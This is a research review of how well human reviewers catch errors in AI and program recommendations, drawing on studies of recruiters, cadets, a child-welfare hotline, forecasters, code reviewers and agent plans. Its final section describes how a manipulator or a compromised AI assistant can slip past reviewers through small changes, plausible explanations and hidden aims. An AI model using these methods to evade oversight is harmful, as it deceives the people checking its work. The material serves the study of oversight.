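A rational reviewer flags fewer recommendations when errors are rare, which explains some of the misses. But a reviewer may also stop gathering evidence, which makes them less able to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled that choice and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a reviewer decides whether a job candidate is good, and a correct decision is worth 1. The program sends a signal about the candidate. The reviewer can go along with the signal or pay a cost C, somewhere between 0 and ½, to examine the candidate and learn the truth. Examining is worth the cost only when the signal leaves enough doubt, so the reviewer examines a candidate if

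C ≤ P(good | signal) ≤ 1 − C

A more precise program produces more signals that leave little doubt, so the reviewer examines fewer candidates. Suppose that half the candidates are good and that each examination reduces the payoff by a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If the program alone is right 75% of the time, the reviewer examines 80% of the candidates, and only 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If the program alone is right 87.5% of the time, the reviewer examines about 41%, and 1.6% of the final decisions are wrong. The better program makes half as many mistakes, but the share that the reviewer catches falls from 96% to about 88%. With a perfect program the reviewer examines nobody and every decision is right, so accuracy falls and then rises again as the program improves.

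The reviewer in this example is behaving sensibly, because the time saved matters more to them than the extra errors do. But the errors harm their employer, who gains nothing from the reviewer's spare time.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so each had a correct answer. Three of the four groups received recommendations from a program and were told how accurate it was. The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the program, learning after each whether they had been right. The results cover only the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters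 who failed an attention check.

| Program's stated accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

(The figures for the three groups with a program add its estimated effect to the average of the group without one.)

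Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application when they had the weaker program, but it is less certain that this made them more accurate. The one-point gap between the groups with the 75% and 85% programs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua bases the claim that the weaker program led to better decisions mainly on a ten-point score that also counts each recruiter's confidence. Even on that score, the difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

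The paper's tables don't give a catch rate, but one follows from the figures above. Every final mistake is either a wrong recommendation that the recruiter followed or a correct one that the recruiter rejected. It follows that:

wrong recommendations followed = (share followed + program's error rate − recruiters' accuracy) / 2

With the 85% program, this is (74 + 15 − 74) / 2, or 7.5 in every 100 applications. The program was wrong on 15, so the recruiters caught about half of its errors. They also rejected about 22% of its correct recommendations. With the 75% program, the same calculation gives a hit rate of about 94% and a false alarm rate of 31%. The 94% is doubtful because it would mean that the recruiters and the program almost never made the same mistake, although recruiters working alone got 28% of the applications wrong. It also depends on rounded accuracy figures. If the program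 had been wrong 28% of the time instead of 25%, the hit rate would be about 90%. In these estimates, people still caught a larger share of the weaker program's errors, as the model predicts.

The recruiters reviewing the 85% program scored 74%. They would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, so overall they did not follow the program too much. They missed half of its errors but also rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations, so the same people showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion within the same hour. The group with the near-perfect program departed from it 15% of the time, and almost every departure was a mistake. The model rules out such mistakes by assuming that anyone who makes the effort to examine a candidate learns the truth, so distrusting the program can waste a reviewer's effort but never make a decision worse.

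Experience made the recruiters rely less on the program, which helped with the 75% program and hurt with the near-perfect one. The near-perfect program raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by about 17 percentage points but that of experienced ones by only 11. The gain from the 75% program came almost entirely from the experienced group.

Recruiters in the hiring task could invite as many candidates as they liked, so they never had to turn one away to accept another. The relief reviewer does face that trade-off, so each check would take more effort, and in the model reviewers check less often when checking takes more effort.

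### Refusing a strike is different from finding an error

The largest recent study of military decisions appears to contradict all this. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, tested a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). This preference was especially strong when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

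This is serious evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. The sample is large, the participants belong to the relevant profession, and the interface resembles one in real use. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, and argues that much legal writing on the subject has assumed automation bias without testing for it.

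But the experiment compares how people treat human and machine recommendations, so it can't show how often they catch wrong ones. Officers who approved 90% of the mistaken strikes proposed by human analysts and 80% of those proposed by a machine would show algorithm aversion, since they trust the machine less, but they would still miss four out of five of its errors. If approvals fell from 80 in 100 to 70 when the label changed from "human" to "AI", the ten extra refusals might all be bad targets or all be good ones. Willingness to approve reflects people's threshold for approval, but doesn't by itself measure their sensitivity, which is how well they tell good targets from bad. To measure that, an experimenter would have to fix in advance which targets are mistaken and count refusals separately for each kind.

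The comparison with human analysts also matters because someone who defers to any confident recommendation can show automation bias without preferring machines to people.

Kahn and colleagues measured responses to advice that was definitely wrong. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had 10 or 7 seconds, depending on the round. After answering, they received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. To look for automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants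 could check all the features themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups. If not switching counts as catching the error, cadets caught about 92% of wrong recommendations and the public about 82%.

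Both catch rates are probably too high. The study counts advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer to match it, so someone who had already made the same mistake as the advice appears to count as having rejected it. This could have happened often, because in the practice rounds the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 77% for cadets. If people did about as well in the test as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in only about half of the public's trials, and in those trials they switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. The same estimate for cadets is about 11%. That would put the catch rates nearer 65% for the public and 89% for cadets.

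The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and describes this as algorithm aversion. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so this would mean people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The 45% is therefore not a reliable false alarm rate.

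It is also unclear what the cadets' result shows about training. They were better at the task to begin with, knew more about AI, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for every other difference between officer cadets and other students. The cadets did respond to relevant information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made almost no difference.

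Answering before seeing any advice probably helped both groups, because wrong advice could then mislead them only if they changed their minds. The pilots who received a proposed route, like the relief reviewer, saw the program's answer before forming their own. Independent evidence can also make people less likely to follow wrong advice. In experiments on ethical choices in battle published by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. A person reviewing a list of deliveries in an office lacks that kind of evidence because they can't see the roads.

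### Reviewing plans written by language models

More recent experiments use *agents*, programs built on a language model that write a plan and then carry it out with software tools. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent acted, some could check and correct each action as the agent took it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

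Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and mistaken actions, which improved the results, but it did not make them better at judging which results to trust. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. In some tasks, participants' edits made the plan worse, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Those who took part also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident in their decisions.

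Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about detection. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people had rated as risky, and all three sound plans were for low-risk tasks, so a participant who distrusted a flawed plan may have spotted the flaw or may just have been nervous about money. The standard for a sound plan was also strict. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 5, and trusting any plan that scored below 5 counted as a misjudgment. A plan could cover everything the user asked for and still score 2 because it put two actions into a single step, which the agent's software couldn't handle. The tutorial explained this rule, but a person booking a repair would be unlikely to look for that kind of fault.

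People can miss errors even when they are actively checking for them. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants who wanted to find where an agent had gone wrong looked through its history of actions and screenshots. Some passed over the original mistake because the agent had kept working afterwards, and they expected it to correct itself later. The relief reviewer could likewise pass over a wrong departure time, assuming that a later line in the plan makes up for it.

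*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When shown a long display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. People in such studies are not especially gullible. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of verifying answers at 5.3. They spent between 70 and 171 minutes on a tutorial and on correcting plans for four problems, which is longer than most workplaces would give a reviewer for that many plans.

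Researchers have also begun to plant errors in plans, which lets them count how many of the errors people find. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used plans with a missing step, a wrong step, an unnecessary step or steps in the wrong order, all designed to look like mistakes an AI system might make. However, different tasks contained different types of error, so if people missed one type more often, the cause might be the task rather than the type of error.

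### From about half to nine-tenths

The experiments that allow an estimate give the following catch rates.

| Source | Reviewers and task | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Airline pilots offered a poor route | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Dell’Acqua | Recruiters with an 85% accurate program | About 50%, inferred |
| Dell’Acqua | Recruiters with a 75% accurate program | About 90%, inferred |
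| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets identifying aircraft | 89–92% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public identifying aircraft | 65–82% |

Only the pilots reviewed a plan, and that study tested ten pilots on one bad route. The other rows come from separate yes-or-no judgments, which are easier to check than a list of competing deliveries. The range could also extend lower, since Skitka's students in the simulated cockpit resisted at most 35% of the wrong directives.

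An average of these figures would not represent any of the groups studied. The cadets' task had a visible answer and they had already committed to their own, while the pilots had to imagine how a forecast might fail. Recruiters doing identical work caught about half of one program's errors and nearly all of another's, so the catch rate can vary even when the task and the kind of reviewer are the same. Rejecting a bad recommendation also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a pilot who turned down the route between the storms could still have chosen a wasteful one.

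The recruiters also raised more false alarms than an agency might tolerate. If the relief reviewer performed like the recruiters with the 85% program, on a list of 1,000 deliveries with 20 wrong ones, they would catch about ten of the errors and object to more than 200 correct deliveries. If they performed like the recruiters with the 75% program, they would catch nearly all 20 errors and object to about 300 correct deliveries.

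In practice the reviewer would probably flag fewer deliveries than that and catch fewer errors, because errors were far more common in these experiments than they usually are in a working system. The pilots received a poor proposal in one case out of four, the recruiters' programs were wrong 15% or 25% of the time, and half of the advice about aircraft was false. On the relief list, only 2% of the deliveries are wrong.

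## Are gross mismatches caught more reliably than small errors?

The catch rates so far mix different kinds of error, and few studies vary how large or how visible an error is. *EduPanel* varied size, and the further off a falsified rating was, the more often experts caught it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied visibility by giving programmers defects that either did or did not make an automatic check fail. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) planted four types of error in figures that people had to verify, but different types appeared in different tables, so the tables may account for some of the difference in catch rates between types.

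Other evidence allows only an inference about size. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a software fault that produced errors of many sizes at a real child-welfare hotline, but the errors weren't randomly assigned. Records from demand planners show how much people changed a forecast, which is at best a sign of how wrong they thought it was. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave every teacher in its experiment an error of the same size, so it can't show whether teachers would have missed a smaller error more often, but it does show how people respond to a large, plainly visible one. Only the hotline and the forecasts involve allocation or planning.

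### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener at the county's hotline decides whether to send an investigator. The county has the resources to investigate only about 45% of the cases in which the screener has a choice. In August 2016 it gave screeners a program that uses public records to score each call from 1 to 20 on how likely the children are to enter care or be reported again. If the score for entering care is 18 or higher, the program marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

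After the launch, faulty database queries fed the program zeros in place of some real values, so a family with a history of contact with the authorities could appear to have none. Other inputs differed for ordinary reasons, such as when staff later identified a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores screeners should have seen up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores on the screen. Most were identical or very close, but some displayed scores were more than 12 points too low.

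Screeners overrode the program, by not sending an investigator, in 34% of all the cases it marked mandatory and in 43% of those it marked by mistake. That difference corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2, or slightly more, because the 34% includes the mistaken marks. Many of the mistaken scores were probably only a point or two too high, and the families really were close to the limit.

Screeners did better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.8. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

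Screeners did not miss the largest underestimates more often than the small ones. Calls that deserved a mandatory mark led to an investigation about equally often whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. To keep that rate steady, screeners had to depart further from the score when the error was larger. When scores were too high, they showed this skill only at the top of the scale. Elsewhere, they investigated those calls about as often as calls with correct scores in the same range. They may have been more willing to risk a needless visit than to risk leaving a child in danger.

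The screeners knew what the caller had reported, and they could open the county's records, which still held the history that the program had failed to read. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they studied the events afterwards and could not vary any of it. They couldn't rule out that screeners hired after the launch would have done worse. They also couldn't tell whether screeners would have discovered the fault if the program had displayed its inputs, or would have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records.

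The pattern also doesn't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a screener who read the file first and gave the score little weight would have produced the same difference. Screeners did use the program to some extent, since the share of calls meeting the mandatory standard that led to an investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after. But they apparently compensated for the fault call by call without discovering it. A screener with the family's file open could spot a large underestimate as a gross mismatch without noticing the subtle error in the query that caused it.

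### Large and small changes to demand forecasts

Demand planners review a program's forecasts of how much of each product a company will sell, and change some of them. Companies use these forecasts to plan production and delivery. Because actual sales are later known, researchers can check every change against the outcome, which they can seldom do with an allocation.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. In an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) counted how often planners moved a forecast in the right direction.

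| Planner's change | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, one retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small reduction | 63% | 77% |
| Large reduction | 79% | 82% |

A change counts as small here if it was below the median for its direction and company. The median increase was 20% at the manufacturers and 33% at the retailer, so a "small" change could still be substantial.

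A planner who moves a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse by going too far. If the program predicts sales of 100 and the company sells 105, a planner who raises the forecast to 120 has tripled the error. At the retailer, half of the increases went in the wrong direction and another third overshot. The median error grew from 21% to 43% for forecasts that planners raised, but fell from 25% to 21% for those they lowered.

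The size of a planner's change is an imperfect measure of the size of the error in the forecast. Fildes and colleagues treat it as a sign of how reliable the planner considered the information behind the change. A planner who knows about a major promotion makes a large change, while one with only a vague feeling makes a small one. Small changes may therefore do harm because the forecast needed no correction. If so, they are false alarms and provide little evidence about whether planners can find small errors.

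The program's own errors show more directly whether planners were picking out real mistakes. The manufacturers' planners were, since the forecasts they raised had been about 10% too low in the median case and those they reduced had been 14% too high. The forecasts that the retailer's planners reduced had also been too high, by 22%, but those they raised had not tended to be too low.

The manufacturers' planners also left some very large errors uncorrected. Among the forecasts they did not adjust, the median error was 14% but the average was 61%, so a minority were badly wrong. Repeating the previous month's sales would have produced an average error of 38%, so some of those errors were probably foreseeable. The planners had hundreds of products to cover and may have missed even obvious errors in products whose recent sales they did not check.

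Later studies confirm that reductions work better than increases, but they give less support to the idea that large changes are generally good. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI-generated forecasts at a European retailer. Large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically helped for only just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, especially large ones.

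The 2025 reanalysis also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the program lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. This weakens the comparison with the hotline, where the screeners' advantage came from records the program had misread. It also makes large corrections harder to interpret, because a planner can be confident for a bad reason.

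### Errors that reviewers cannot perceive

A reviewer may miss a small error because it is too slight to notice, because they never gather the evidence that would expose it, or because they see it and decide it isn't worth correcting. A missed error can fit all three explanations, but each requires a different remedy.

The rising catch rate in *EduPanel* supports the idea that small errors are harder to perceive, as signal detection theory would predict. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an expert might notice a two-point difference and accept it as another reasonable opinion. Forecasting research offers some further support. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in a retail field experiment that human changes to machine forecasts helped most when uncertainty was low and the forecast horizon was long. Fildes and colleagues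 likewise found that changes helped more for products with steadier sales. When sales vary a lot, a forecast that is 10% too low is hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error.

Beck and colleagues show why the numerical size of an error can be misleading. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, workers saw a table and a claim about it, such as how much the company emitted in a given category in 2020, and had to say whether the claim was correct. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

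Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A swapped digit may change a number very little, but participants could spot it by comparing the number with the correct one on the same screen. Someone who didn't understand the emissions rules could study the table closely and still find nothing wrong.

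Knowing the rules mattered for correct figures too. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure, because recognising it required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. More suspicion would therefore not have solved the problem, since people who couldn't apply the rules missed real errors and also objected to a figure that was right. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). These results come from ten tables and people with no special training, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a relief agency, where a logistics officer would know rules that a newcomer does not.

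### Checks that never reach the error

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked what people did while reviewing code, which let them see where each review failed. The 36 participants all had at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

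Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Silent defects could still be serious. In one task, the agent had to calculate what a member owed after charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. This would have produced wrong bills in real use, yet neither the supplied example nor a test with cancelled charges revealed it. To expose the defect by testing, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

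In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code beyond the compulsory test. In 23 of those cases, however, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. In another five, they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the actual defect.

For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five cases, the evidence appeared on the screen but the participant misread it. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Most failures therefore fit the explanation that reviewers never gather the right evidence, and reading the screen more carefully would have helped with only a few.

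Participants seldom knew when they had missed a defect. For 79% of the unresolved defects, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a much better indicator, at 5.8 minutes for missed defects and 10.8 for resolved ones, though part of that difference is the time it takes to make a repair. A relief agency would therefore learn little about which plans still contained errors by asking its reviewers how confident they were.

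After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the remaining three. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but the checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Seeing an obvious failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The 39% average also depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest task.

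### Errors that reviewers see and leave

Goulas and colleagues showed each of 1,339 teachers in schools across Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, which gave the teachers all the evidence they needed to check the grade. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The experimenters attributed the proposed grade either to a colleague or to an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

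The proposed grade was always three points off, and on average teachers corrected only part of the error. When the proposed grade was too harsh, their own grades still differed from the fair one by about 1.4 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and by about 1.6 if it was labelled as the AI system's. The remaining gap was about 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% larger after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposed grade was too generous, the gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points and the label made no clear difference.

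The averages don't show whether most teachers partly corrected the grade or some corrected it fully while others left it alone. The error was large and visible, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that teachers didn't notice it or lacked evidence, unless many skipped the list. Some may have believed that a fair grade depends on more than the number of correct answers. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. But such beliefs can't explain why the label mattered, because both groups had the same exercise.

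Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. This explanation is doubtful because teachers in the harsh condition rated the AI's ability below a human grader's, and they gave their ratings only after choosing a grade. Reactions to the AI label also differ between settings. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer and found that planners corrected forecasting errors more strongly when the system that made them was called AI. Unlike the teachers, planners see a system's performance over time and can be disappointed by it.

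Beck and colleagues tested more directly whether people leave errors because correcting them takes effort. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors but also objected to fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the other group). They seem to have had a higher threshold for flagging rather than a reduced ability to see errors. They may have let errors pass to save effort, or having to supply the answer may have made them drop objections they couldn't support.

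In the same experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. If people had been noticing many errors and ignoring them out of laziness, a reward should have helped, although this one may have been too small to matter. One of the programmers in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to warrant more effort. A reviewer who thinks this way decides how much to check before knowing whether there is anything to find, and can fail to gather evidence as a result.

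A relief reviewer usually has to do more to correct an error than type a number. A reviewer who notices vaccines on an open truck has to find a refrigerated one, and taking it from another route may leave the district on that route without medicine. If a few extra keystrokes can make people flag fewer errors, having to rebuild part of a plan could discourage flagging even more, including when the mismatch is obvious. No experiment described here has tested this with deliveries that compete for the same trucks.

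## Can reviewers detect deliberate, targeted manipulation?

Someone who manipulates the relief list can choose where to change it, whereas an accidental error can land anywhere, including places where the reviewer is bound to look. The official who wants fuel for the depot can change only 12 of the 1,000 deliveries, but the outdated census distorts the plan for every district that people have left or fled to. The official can also keep the changes small. Raising a damage score from 6 to 7 out of 10 looks like an ordinary revision, unlike a jump from 2 to 10. The note about blocked roads answers the question the reviewer is most likely to ask.

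These precautions limit what a manipulator can gain. Twelve truckloads are worth less than a hundred, and one extra point of damage may not be enough to redirect the fuel. So a manipulator has to weigh the gain against the risk of discovery.

Whether the reviewer could find the manipulation also depends on which part of the process the official changes. If the official falsifies an input, such as a damage score, the deliveries and the program's reasons will still match the scores. The reviewer could then find the manipulation only by checking the scores against an outside source, such as a photograph of the village.

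If the official edits the recommendation after the program produces it, the fuel deliveries no longer match the damage scores, and the reviewer could expose the change by running the program again. That check fails if someone has built the hidden aim into the program, because a second run would produce the same list. The reviewer would then have to work out what the program would have recommended without that aim.

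An official can change the program's explanation without changing the scores or the deliveries. Suppose the program mistakenly overestimates a district's need for fuel, and the official, who welcomes the error, replaces the stated reason with a more convincing one. To detect this, the reviewer has to check whether the new reason is true and whether the program used it.

### False patient data in German transplant centres

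In a scandal that became public in Germany in 2012, hospital staff falsified the inputs to a real allocation system, which followed a fixed rule.

Eurotransplant, an agency serving eight countries, decides which patients on its waiting lists receive donated organs. The medical director of Germany's organ transplant foundation told the broadcaster DW that, for livers, a doctor at a transplant centre registers the patient and supplies laboratory results, which go into a score. A higher score moves the patient up the list. About 12,000 people were waiting for an organ, and surgeons had carried out only 4,000 transplants in the previous year.

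The score, known as MELD, combines three blood values. One of them, creatinine, reflects how well the kidneys work, and the formula assigns a value of 4 milligrams per decilitre to anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week. For a patient whose real value is 1, a false dialysis entry therefore adds 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40. The news site The Local reported that liver patients' records often listed invented kidney problems.

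In late July 2012, prosecutors began investigating the doctor who had headed the transplant department at the university hospital in Göttingen. They accused him of changing data in at least 25 cases, DW reported, and charged him with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of grievous bodily harm. They found no evidence of bribery. The doctor denied the charges, and the court in Göttingen acquitted him in 2015.

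The case prompted audits across the country. A monitoring commission examined the liver transplants of 2010 and 2011 at all 24 German liver programmes. In September 2013 it reported serious violations at four of them, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster (DRZE, *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*). It concluded that people there had systematically and deliberately misstated facts, including laboratory findings and the need for dialysis, to favour certain patients. The Leipzig clinic said it had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012 (Medical Xpress, 2013). A check of 33 centres and 60 transplant programmes also found three violations at the Charité hospital in Berlin and irregularities in Regensburg and Hamburg (The Local).

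Anyone at Eurotransplant who read one of these registrations would have seen a very ill liver patient whose kidneys were also failing, which is a common combination. The score was correctly calculated from the laboratory values, but those came from the hospital that stood to gain from them, and Eurotransplant had no second set to compare them with. Independent organisations audited Eurotransplant every year and it held a quality management certificate, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Organ donation* (2012). But an agency that follows its procedures perfectly can still give a liver to the wrong person if the laboratory values are false.

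The evidence of manipulation was in the hospitals. The main suspect in Göttingen reportedly often left inconsistencies in the patient files, which someone reading the files could have found. During the scandal, the doctor Jan Gummert told DW that doctors should check each other's data, which would have given a second doctor a chance to notice such inconsistencies.

The victims could not raise the alarm either, because a patient who waited too long had no way of knowing that someone had jumped ahead. Eurotransplant's medical director told a newspaper, quoted by The Local, that even afterwards it would be very difficult to prove who had suffered, because the delay passed down the list and might have harmed the fifteenth patient rather than the first fourteen.

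The scandal can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many registrations were falsified. The auditors could count the cases in which the records disagreed, but they might have missed a centre that had falsified every record consistently. They also knew what to look for, because they had learned from the Göttingen case which entries were worth falsifying.

### Checking a false input against another source

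Reviewers can do much better when they have evidence that the manipulator can't alter. Experiments with drone operators have measured this. An attacker can feed a drone false satellite-navigation signals, so that it reports one position while flying over another. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, proposed that operators check the drone's reported position by comparing the camera view with the map.

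Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, describe an experiment in which 36 people supervised simulated drones and made 641 such comparisons. They were wrong in 15% of the checks that relied on road patterns and about 20% of those that relied on terrain or landmarks. Overall, they recognised 78% of the real attacks and mistook 16% of the false alarms for attacks, for a d′ of about 1.8. The experts who looked for falsified ratings in *EduPanel* reached a d′ of only 1.4, even for the largest errors.

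The operators had considerable help. A notification told them which drone might be under attack, so they never had to suspect an attack unprompted, and about half of the notifications were genuine. An attacked drone also turned at least 30 degrees off course. Elfar and colleagues point out that a careful attacker can push a drone off course in small steps, so an operator who checked early would see nearly the right stretch of ground.

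In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) had 32 air force officers supervise an unmanned ground vehicle through eight scenarios, some with cyberattacks. A separate monitoring system sometimes raised an alert. When the alert was false, the officers gave a highly desirable response 95.3% of the time. When an attack came without an alert, they still became more suspicious and looked for more information. But they took longer to respond, 17.2% of their responses were less desirable, and another 21.9% counted as relying too much on the system.

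Across the scenarios, more suspicious officers responded more slowly and less well. A confusing attack could have caused both the suspicion and the poor response, so this doesn't show that suspicion harmed their judgment. Still, these officers often sensed that something was wrong but couldn't decide what to do about it. A relief reviewer with a vague doubt about the fuel deliveries and no photograph of the villages would be in the same position.

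### Advice with a hidden aim

Most experiments on manipulation have changed the recommendation and left people to judge it from what they can see. In a hiring experiment cited by *BiasLab* (2026), people who received advice from a racially biased AI system picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without the advice chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

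*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people notice that an AI assistant has been compromised. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks with assistants that the researchers had compromised. The nine tasks included choosing the best job candidate from a pile of CVs and the best transport for a trip, which are close to allocation and planning. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

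With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases, including "unsure" answers. In 2.7% of cases, they also correctly said what was wrong. For the trip, where the assistant inflated one price to push a preferred company, 7.9% noticed anything. Before the experiment, three-quarters of the participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

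These percentages are rough because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. A bigger problem is that every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate. Alerts that interrupted the work raised the share of people who noticed something to 25%, but without that rate we can't tell whether the alerts helped people distinguish honest output from dishonest output or only made them more willing to say that something was odd.

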